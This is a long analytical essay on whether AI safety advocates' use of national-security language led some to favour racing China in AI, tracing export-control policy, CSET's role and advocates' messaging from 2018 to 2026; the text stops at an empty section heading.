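# National-security language and changing beliefs about racing China among AI safety advocates

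## What it would mean for advocates to talk themselves into racing

AI safety advocates seek policy to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, whether because someone misuses it or because humans lose control of it. In Washington, many of them have used the language of national security, presenting AI risk as a threat from rival states, above all China, or as a matter for defence and intelligence agencies. That language may make policymakers more willing to listen, but it is also close to the argument that the United States should race, meaning that it should develop more capable AI faster than it otherwise would to stay ahead of a rival. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a fear of losing control of AI.

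Some advocates may have come to believe that conclusion through belief drift, a gradual change in belief caused by people's roles, what they say or the company they keep rather than by new evidence. No study has measured these advocates' beliefs before and after they adopted the language. The evidence is therefore indirect, and interpreting it requires care about what would count as a change in belief.

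### The advocates and their funders

Some of the people in question are think-tank researchers, and others are fellows in government. The best-known think tank is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run the RAND Corporation. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni. Not every fellow is an advocate. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon said it takes no policy positions, and a person close to the institute described fellows with a wide range of views, including some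 who are sceptical of AI safety concerns altogether.

Campaigners form a looser group, ranging from the Center for AI Safety, which registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, to activists who want a public campaign for a pause. Company leaders who warn about the AI they sell, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, form another group.

Much of the money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. A later digest, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, puts its AI safety grants at about $400 million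 in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. For 2025 the digest also lists $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $35 million from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, though many of its figures are best guesses. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million and is a major donor to CSET, so a researcher, a fellow and a campaigner may all depend on one grant-maker. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. The donors' priorities differ, though, and Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

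### Chips and decisive leads

Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few firms can make. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling access to those chips. Its main instrument in American policy has been export controls, which restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The broad controls on China date from October 2022. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces compute governance to AI alignment circles. He says its early proponents wanted to prevent misuse by anyone and narrowed their attention to China only in 2021 and 2022.

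The fear behind that narrowing is of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", which is far more than having the best model on the market. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being slightly ahead would ever be enough. If capability rises in numbered levels, they suggest, an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Laggards can also steal a leader's models or sabotage its data centres, which makes a wide lead hard to gain.

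### Four beliefs inside one

The claim "We should race China" rests on at least four separate opinions, and a person can change any of them without changing the others.

One question is whether China is racing at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to signs in 2025 that nobody was in a true race: governments invested little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights for anyone to use. The belief that China is racing can make itself true, because if the United States races in response, China has a reason to start.

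Advocates could also change their minds about how bad a Chinese lead would be. Amodei holds that it would pose "grave danger" to the world, because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are taking care to avoid, and could otherwise use AI-driven weapons to dominate democracies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States needs capable defences but finds the rest of the argument more asserted than shown. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A country might have the best model in September but not in October. An advocate who at first feared a decisive strategic advantage, and now talks about any Chinese lead with the same alarm, has changed position, perhaps without noticing.

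People also disagree about how much racing raises the risk of an accident, meaning a catastrophe that nobody intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it raises the risk a good deal. If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also stop being useful, since a racing developer can't hold back a system that fails them without falling behind. On the other side, researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them, in which case a slowdown would also delay safety work. And a leader that is comfortably ahead could use some of its lead to work more cautiously, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the probability of disaster is fixed and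 says it depends on how people build and govern AI. Someone who shares that view could easily conclude that a careful racer adds little danger.

The last issue is whether an agreement is feasible. Bitter rivals struck arms-control deals during the Cold War, but a deal on AI would need ways to verify compliance and punish cheating, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which limits on chips could not prevent. They are more hopeful about joint research on safety.

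### When racing is worse

The four beliefs feed into one comparison. Racing is the worse choice when

a × C > b × V

where a is the chance of catastrophe that racing adds, C is the loss if catastrophe comes, b is the amount by which racing reduces the chance of a rival's victory, and V is the loss if the rival wins.

The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the United States holds back and 18% if it races, so a is 0.08. The advocate also thinks the chance of a Chinese victory is 20% if the United States holds back and 8% if it races, so b is 0.12. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a Chinese victory as a loss of 40, then a × C is 8 and b × V is 4.8, so racing is worse. The table changes one belief at a time.

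| Belief that changes | Invented change | a × C | b × V | Racing is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting numbers | 8 | 4.8 | worse |
| China is racing hard | Chinese victory: 33% without an American race, 12% with one | 8 | 8.4 | better |
| A Chinese victory would be worse | V rises from 40 to 70 | 8 | 8.4 | better |
| Racing adds less accident risk | Catastrophe with a race: 14%, not 18% | 4 | 4.8 | better |
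| No agreement is feasible | Without an American race: catastrophe 14%, Chinese victory 28% | 4 | 8 | better |

Any one of the changes is enough to reverse the verdict, but only because the starting numbers are fairly close to the point where it flips. Many effective altruists count human extinction as the loss of all future generations as well as the present one. If they therefore set C at 1,000 instead of 100, none of the four changes comes close to reversing the verdict. To favour racing, they would have to believe that it adds almost no risk, or that a Chinese victory would be permanent and nearly as bad as extinction. People in this circle could plausibly hold the second belief, since many of them fear a totalitarian state that can never be removed. If these advocates' views have drifted, the change is most likely to be in those two beliefs.

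Two mistakes are easy to make in using the formula. One is to define catastrophe too narrowly, when it has to include disasters from anyone's AI and any war that the race provokes. If American restraint hands the lead to a less careful Chinese laboratory, *a* shrinks and could turn negative, which is why Amodei's remark about Chinese projects running the risks matters so much to his case. The other mistake is to overlook that *b* depends on how China responds.

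Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the reply with a simple game between two states, using illustrative payoffs. As supporters of racing see it, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both held back. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1, because of the added risk, and that of a lone racer to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Now a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better to race against a rival that races, getting 1 instead of 0. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, while a China hawk, someone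 who would rather confront or constrain China than accommodate it, will usually think it does not.

### Chip controls and racing

Export controls are the policy on which safety advocates and China hawks most visibly agree, but supporting them doesn't prove that an advocate favors racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim is to speed up its own development and get there first. They note that such a state has reason both to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. Support for chip controls therefore overlaps with racing, but the controls serve only the second purpose.

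An advocate can want to slow a rival country so that their own can slow down too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. The two requests are connected because he thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Export controls lengthen that lead and so allow more delay. It is uncertain whether anyone would use the extra time to slow down, and a company in commercial competition has reasons not to.

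Conversely, the Trump administration has said it is determined to win the AI race while repeatedly loosening export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. Some people also favour controls for reasons that have little to do with who wins the race. One Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, studied whether controls could reduce risks where AI and biology overlap.

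Helen Toner of CSET told interviewer Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on what export controls are for. She said "China bad" was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on, so a measure that would hurt China could win support without a clear goal. Advocates also disagree about what their support for the controls amounts to. In an online discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project style AI*, one participant calls export controls a declaration of hostility that is sufficient to start an arms race. Another associates an arms race with rapidly stockpiling weapons and is unsure that controls qualify. Controls may have a hostile effect even where the intent is to slow down. But judging what advocates believe requires knowing their intent, and what they would do with a longer lead is a better test of that than whether they support controls.

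### Five explanations for a more hawkish movement

Suppose that safety advocates as a group do sound more hawkish than they once did. At least five things could produce that.

Advocates may be speaking strategically, without having changed their beliefs. Psychologists use the term "audience tuning" for adjusting what one says to fit a listener's known views. Rendall and colleagues allow for something similar among promoters of the race story in general, some of whom probably believe it while others may be exaggerating the threat.

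Or the advocates may have persuaded themselves. In self-persuasion, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory, people come to believe something more strongly because they have argued for it. An advocate who writes a dozen memos on the Chinese threat has to find reasons to take the threat seriously each time, and may come to believe them.

Social pressure can change beliefs without any argument. A person who takes a job among China hawks hears the hawks' assumptions daily and faces social consequences for disagreeing. Funding can exert similar pressure. In a forum thread, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter relays a complaint by the campaigner Holly Elmore that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because these could jeopardise their influence. This account is second-hand and concerns what people fund more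 than what they believe.

Selection can change a group's average view even if nobody changes their mind. If hawkish applicants get the Washington jobs and doubters leave for other work, the movement's advocacy becomes more hawkish.

Finally, advocates may have changed their beliefs reasonably, in response to evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the export controls, and a sensible person might have raised their estimate of China's chances.

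| Explanation | Private views | Timing | If incentives change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic speech | Stay put, and differ from public statements | Tone shifts with the audience, even within one week | Tone changes back at once |
| Self-persuasion | Move towards what the person has argued | Belief follows advocacy, most in those who argued most | New belief outlasts the reason for speaking |
| Social pressure | Move, or go unspoken; anonymous answers are less hawkish than signed ones | Change follows a new job or new colleagues, with or without advocacy | Fades when the person changes company |
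| Selection | Stay put in each individual | Average moves with hiring, departures and grants | Average moves back slowly, through turnover |
| Reasonable updating | Move, for reasons the person can name | Change follows events, and outsiders with no stake move too | No effect; only new evidence reverses it |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and strategic speech may well be the first stage of self-persuasion. Self-persuasion and reasonable updating are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the advocate sincerely holds the new view and can give reasons for it. Considering the four component beliefs separately helps. DeepSeek's releases are evidence about how close China is, but they provide almost no evidence about how dangerous it is to build superintelligence in a hurry. If an advocate's estimate of accident risk fell in the same months without separate evidence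 for lowering it, something other than reasonable updating probably caused the change. This test is imperfect because some of the beliefs should change together. For example, if China is racing hard, it is also a less likely partner in an agreement.

Amodei's case shows how little outsiders can establish about whether an advocate has talked himself into racing. In 2017 he warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 Triolo was describing him in the Cairo Review as a staunch proponent of winning that race, and in September 2026 he asked the industry to slow down while still seeking a wider American lead. He might have held one view throughout and emphasised different parts of it at different times. He might equally have argued himself into wanting the US to win, absorbed that view from officials and investors, or formed it in response to the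 progress of Chinese laboratories. The state-run Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes his position to business motives in its title, which would make it strategic speech on behalf of a company rather than a cause.

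## The policy record from 2018 to 2026

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", the best-known policy report in early 2018 by researchers worried about dangerous AI, dealt with misuse by anyone. By 2026, people from the same circles were asking Congress to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China. Policy papers, regulations and testimony show when much of that change happened and who argued for what.

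### From misuse to China

In February 2018, twenty-six researchers, including some at OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda, and did not single out one country as the danger. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, credits three of them, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark (who later co-founded Anthropic), with drawing attention to computing power as a key factor.

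China was part of the AI policy debate by January 2019. The Commerce Department had asked the public whether it should restrict exports of AI and other emerging technologies, and Matheny (2019) replied for the newly founded CSET. He warned of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI, but advised against most of the controls the department might have imposed.

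Matheny thought software was a poor target for restrictions because officials would struggle to define it, anyone can copy it, and restricting it would drive away foreign researchers and cut the profits that paid for American research. He saw that last effect as a drawback, though an advocate who wanted AI to advance more slowly everywhere might have welcomed it. He did favor restricting products that help authoritarian states censor or watch their citizens.

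Chips were also a poor target, at least for the moment. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, Chinese engineers used a locally designed chip instead, and TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. The Chinese chip industry gained experience and the hundreds of millions of dollars in sales that Intel lost.

Matheny saw more promise in controls on the equipment that makes chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94% of it. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, cost about $120 million and would be hard to smuggle.

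CSET's researchers developed this plan over the next two years. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography as a key constraint on China's ability to make advanced chips. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated Matheny's advice at greater length and added that controls on chips could work only if controls on equipment came first, because otherwise China would build more factories. Meanwhile, the Trump administration took a first step in January 2020, when, according to Bown (2020), it began to require licences for exports of satellite imagery software that uses AI. Flynn thought the government could already control narrow products of this kind.

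Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, or 3% after an adjustment for quality. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, estimated that the adjusted share would fall to 0.2% as existing machines wore out if the three supplier countries refused to sell China the key chipmaking tools. China would then have to buy its best chips from democracies, which could keep selling them for peaceful commercial use while refusing to supply the military and the surveillance agencies. The plan included commercial sales because China would have less reason to make its own chips if it could still buy them.

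This is a severe proposal to constrain China, but it lacks the fear that distinguishes AI safety advocates from other people in Washington. Neither Matheny's letter nor Flynn's paper mentions accidents or loss of control. Khan does discuss safety in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), but as a result of who holds the technology. He wrote that if the United States and its allies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that AI develops "safely and ethically". Khan lists arms races among the dangers, and he imagines China starting them.

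The people making this case were in close touch with AI governance researchers at Oxford. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) reviewed the tools the US government could use to shape AI research. Khan co-wrote it, and the acknowledgements thanked Flynn, Matheny and Toner for comments. Three of the same Oxford group had already written *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) for military and security readers. It opened with the question of how the United States could keep its technological advantage as China rose.

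The National Security Commission on AI brought the equipment proposal to a wider audience. Congress had set up the commission in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair and Matheny among the commissioners. In an early report quoted by the law firm MassPoint, the commission called for controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially in chipmaking equipment. Its final report in 2021 called for similar controls and a large increase in military spending on AI.

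### What the October 2022 rule did

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that required a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, whoever the buyer was. The thresholds combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model together. Exporters also needed licences to supply equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and Americans needed them to work for or support those factories. The bureau phased in the changes over two weeks, starting with the equipment controls.

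Earlier controls had mostly named particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 rule a decisive shift because it targeted the computing power behind frontier AI.

The official reasons were military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and abuses of human rights. AI came in as a means to those ends. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the Bureau's concern that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses. (An exascale machine performs a billion billion calculations a second.)

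Six days later, officials gave a broader reason at a public briefing. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) recounts that they said the rule followed a new approach Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out in September. Under that approach, the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. A government that only wanted to keep chips away from weapons designers might let most commercial buyers through, but keeping the largest possible lead meant stopping those buyers too, as the Bureau did.

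None of these official statements mentioned an AI system that escapes human control. The rule also left a gap for anyone mainly worried about who could train advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* points out that Chinese companies could still rent computing power from cloud providers, inside or outside China. Khan had listed cloud access as something a government might restrict.

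The table sets the rule beside the advice from CSET.

| Source | AI chips | Chipmaking equipment | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | No controls for now | Control it | Democracies' lead in AI is likely to last |
| Flynn, February 2020 | No broad controls yet; restrict military and repressive uses | Control it stringently | AI leadership is America's to lose |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use | Deny key tools, including lithography for 45 nanometres and below | Most capacity is over a decade behind |
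| Khan, January 2021 | Permit most commercial sales; restrict dangerous uses | Deny key tools, materials and factory software | Several generations behind, but could catch up |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Require licences for all powerful chips | Require licences for advanced factories | A growing military threat |

### Did CSET write the policy?

Two critics say this network pushed the government into a hawkish policy. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, from February 2024, says the 2022 controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that senior White House officials had written at length, while on CSET's staff, about using export rules to slow China's AI progress. Triolo says former CSET people in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and heavily influenced Sullivan.

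The careers of the people involved are not in dispute. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the controls to several people who had passed through CSET and the White House science office. It names Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also supported CSET and RAND, which the article describes. This shared funding might give Transformer a reason to play down the network's influence, which makes its account of these careers more credible.

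The contents of the rule support the charge less well. Through January 2021, CSET advised in its publications that the US should keep selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese businesses, and Matheny and Flynn had both warned that broad chip controls would backfire. The government imposed them anyway. The 2022 rule did follow CSET's advice on chipmaking equipment, but it was milder. Its limit for the most common type of advanced chip was 16 nanometres, while Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny China lithography machines for anything at 45 nanometres or below. The papers by CSET's alumni don't show whether they changed their minds once in office, lost an argument, or had wanted chip controls all along.

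The idea of restricting China's chip industry also did not begin with CSET. When Khan and Flynn wrote, the Dutch government had recently declined to renew a licence to ship the most advanced lithography machines to China, a decision they praised. Triolo traces the controls both to compute governance and to enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point" technologies, which Sullivan and congressional critics of China shared for their own reasons. People from CSET most likely influenced the policy without directing it, by supplying expertise and a workable design to a government that already wanted to constrain China.

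Triolo's chronology also needs correcting. He says the focus narrowed from misuse in general to China in particular in 2021 and 2022, but at CSET this had happened by January 2019, in the centre's first weeks. Gradual drift under Washington's influence therefore can't explain why CSET first focused on China, although it might explain later changes.

CSET's defenders could reply with good reason that its early work countered exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. Matheny expected the democratic lead in AI to last. Flynn argued that the United States had historically invested more in AI than China, and was preparing a paper on whether China really had an advantage in data. Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of building its own chipmaking equipment "bleak" for the foreseeable future. Matheny relied on a 2018 study of China's AI strategy by Jeffrey Ding, then at the Future of Humanity Institute.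 Ding later told the Senate intelligence committee that American analysts overestimate China's ability to put AI to use, as Delaney reported in the South China Morning Post.

But in these papers a low estimate of Chinese ability supports a hawkish policy, because equipment controls work only against a country that can't make the equipment. Khan and Flynn's plan depended on China being weak, but they also needed China to be strong enough to worry about, so they warned that subsidised Chinese factories could catch up if the allies kept supplying them. The reply answers the charge that CSET exaggerated China's strength, but not the charge that CSET wanted to hold China back, which its researchers openly said they wanted to do.

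Some of the alarming numbers are also easy to misread. In April 2020 Khan and Flynn put China's share of world chip capacity at 15%, and nine months later Khan put it at 20%. The first figure counts factories by the owner's nationality and the second by location, so only the second includes foreign-owned factories in China, which made up more than 40% of the capacity there. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence of a surge.

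### Two strategies for superintelligence

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, nearly two months after the rule. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration then became more concerned about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and took up the idea that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Because this shift came after the rule, there is reason to be cautious about attributing fear of AGI to officials in October 2022. A few people in government may have held that fear then, but it was not yet common.

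Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, is the most widely read version of the idea. He had worked on the OpenAI team that was supposed to find ways of controlling AI smarter than its makers, and he devotes a chapter to that problem, which he considers solvable but easy to get wrong in a rush. Another chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", is about China. It claims that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a line quoted by Transformer, and calls for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Aschenbrenner connects the two chapters by arguing that a wide lead would leave time for caution. Safety is one of his aims, but he thinks the United States reaches it by winning. Anyone who accepts this can regard working for a faster American programme as safety work. Soon after publication, Aschenbrenner also started an investment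 fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that buys into energy, chips and data centres.

Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.).

"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, is largely an argument against such a programme. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold data and software to AI companies and the Pentagon. They also use the language of strategy, much of it borrowed from the nuclear age. Their central idea is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that sought dominance through superintelligence would have its project sabotaged by rivals, first with cyberattacks and if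 necessary with strikes on its data centres. Rivals would do this because a state that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and because everyone would be in danger if the project's builders lost control.

In the deterrence argument, loss of control is therefore something that states should fear in each other's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and they still want the United States to compete hard in chip manufacturing and military uses of AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a large enough lead would make the world safer, but they think trying to get one would invite an attack. A policymaker who skimmed the passages on China in both documents could easily miss this disagreement about racing.

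### Testimony and proposals since 2025

The government kept tightening the controls until early 2025. The 2022 thresholds still let Nvidia sell Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections, and the Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* records that Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in mid-2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips, which the Trump administration withdrew in May.

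That month Helen Toner of CSET told lawmakers that the controls would work if the government kept enforcing them. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) reports her answer to the objection that DeepSeek had built a strong model despite the controls. She said DeepSeek had bought its chips during the gap in 2023 and could no longer get them, and that its chief executive had called access to advanced chips his biggest limitation. She also asked for further controls on chipmaking equipment.

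CSET's founder opposed controls on AI chips in 2019, and in 2025 one of its leading figures wanted to keep them. In 2020, Flynn objected to chip controls without equipment controls. By 2025 both were in force, and China had a strong incentive to build its own chips whether or not Washington relaxed the controls. Someone could therefore have opposed chip controls in 2019 and supported them in 2025 for the same reasons, without their views having hardened.

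The language around the policy did change. In *Emily Weinstein's Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the CSET researcher described her work as research on national competitiveness, divided into "promote" and "protect". In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a report on computing power with funding from Open Philanthropy. Its aims included denying China computing power that could bring military or strategic advantages and making the United States the world's preferred partner in AI.

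By then Chhabra, who is credited on a 2020 CSET paper about working with allies on AI, had left the White House for Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* previewed his testimony to Congress, in which he planned to say that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" the Chinese Communist Party's AI development and to urge the government to deny China H200-class chips and close equipment loopholes. Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defended the chip controls before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December.

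In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would stop companies from selling key tools to advanced Chinese factories or servicing the tools there. CNAS (2026) supported it as a way to preserve the American lead in computing power. The bill's list of tools includes immersion lithography, which Khan had wanted to deny China in January 2021.

Many others now shared safety advocates' support for export controls. Feith (2026), a former official in both Trump administrations who works at the conservative Hudson Institute, told senators in June that the controls were essential to preserving America's technological, economic and national-security advantages. His case does not depend on any claim about loss of control, and neither do the passages the Washington Examiner quotes from Chhabra's case. By September 2026 President Trump was writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!",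 as Rendall and colleagues note, and Amodei was asking for both a slowdown and stricter chip controls. Calling for controls had become ordinary, but it was still easy to do so without mentioning the safety advocates' distinctive reason, that the technology could escape its makers' control.

### The companies' larger part

Advocates did not create the idea of an AI race. "When the Chips are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, examines the idea's origins and the role of technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Liu's article in Transformer draws heavily on the paper. Hashim edits Transformer, so the shared funder is relevant to the paper too. It matters more here because readers might suspect a publication with these ties of shifting blame onto the industry. However, much of the evidence consists of public statements that anyone can check.

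Some of the language about racing China predates CSET. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors including Palantir and Scale AI, which both won large Pentagon contracts, made similar arguments.

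Companies also cited China to try to prevent regulation, a goal that safety advocates mostly opposed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. In advising the Trump administration on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to China, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds the same argument in debates over antitrust, privacy and industrial policy.

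By 2025 politicians of both parties were repeating that America must beat China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on how the race is used to resist regulation, cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said this and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. Altman, testifying there, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

The division over chip controls is almost the reverse. Nvidia called the controls misguided, and the trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted strengthening them. Anthropic was the main exception among the AI companies. Advocates and their funders did have a distinct influence here. Transformer lists CSET, RAND, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt's own think tank among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI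 adviser, used the same talk of a race to support the opposite policy. He argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology, and that it should therefore sell chips to China.

Advocates therefore share responsibility for one policy and for some of the theory behind it, especially the theory of a decisive strategic advantage. They are much less responsible for the use of China as an argument against regulation, which has damaged their cause. Anthropic is hard to classify because it is a safety-minded company that would also profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

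Some writers doubt that China is in the race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, quotes at length an argument that the race for global dominance began as "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Liu makes a similar case from Chinese planning documents. The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, never mentions AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control. If this is right, the safety advocates who spoke of a race helped spread a mistaken belief, though they may have held it sincerely.

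### What a document cannot reveal

Before he founded CSET, Matheny had studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at the Future of Humanity Institute. His letter of January 2019 gives no hint of that work. But he was writing to an official in charge of export controls, who had asked for advice on them, and a paragraph on extinction would have been out of place. He might have thought loss of control was the greatest danger and left it out. He might equally have meant everything he wrote about competitiveness, or given the two concerns about equal weight.

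It is also hard to tell from later documents what people believed. Chhabra took a consistent public position while working on technology competition at CSET, in the White House and at Anthropic. He may have believed it throughout, or each job may have called for it. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he put his name to "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. He could have believed both if winning meant having the better economy and armed forces without trying for a monopoly on superintelligence. Or he may have written the advertisement for one audience and the paper for another.

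## What advocates say about choosing their words

Matheny, Chhabra and Wang did not explain how their public words related to their private views. Other advocates have openly discussed how they choose their words, mostly on forums where they argue with one another. Much of this discussion comes from people who favour bluntness, because advocates who soften their message for officials have little reason to say so.

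### The watered-down version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff expect AI smarter than people to destroy humanity if anyone builds it before learning how to make it safe. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024), then the institute's communications manager, explained how it meant to argue for a shutdown. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, to stay within the range of views that people in Washington take seriously, and to build up credibility instead of losing it by sounding weird.

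She rejected the advice. She wrote that many other organisations were already taking that approach, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private, "but in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". She also thought that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could move governments to take such a drastic step.

Duleba was writing as a rival of the people she describes. She was explaining why MIRI filled a gap that others had left, and in the same post she told readers that it would soon be raising money for the first time in five years. She names nobody, gives no numbers, and doesn't say which of MIRI's views these people share in private. Someone could agree that superintelligence might kill everyone without agreeing that governments should close the laboratories. She also doesn't mention China, so the watered-down messages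 she had in mind could have been about deepfakes or voluntary testing.

If she is right, though, the people she describes had been understating views they still held, which is evidence against belief drift among them, at least up to 2024.

MIRI's example suggests that a group can seek out a national-security audience without adopting its language. Duleba hoped to reach policy advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with national-security experience, and she planned to be as blunt with them as with anyone else.

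### In the meetings

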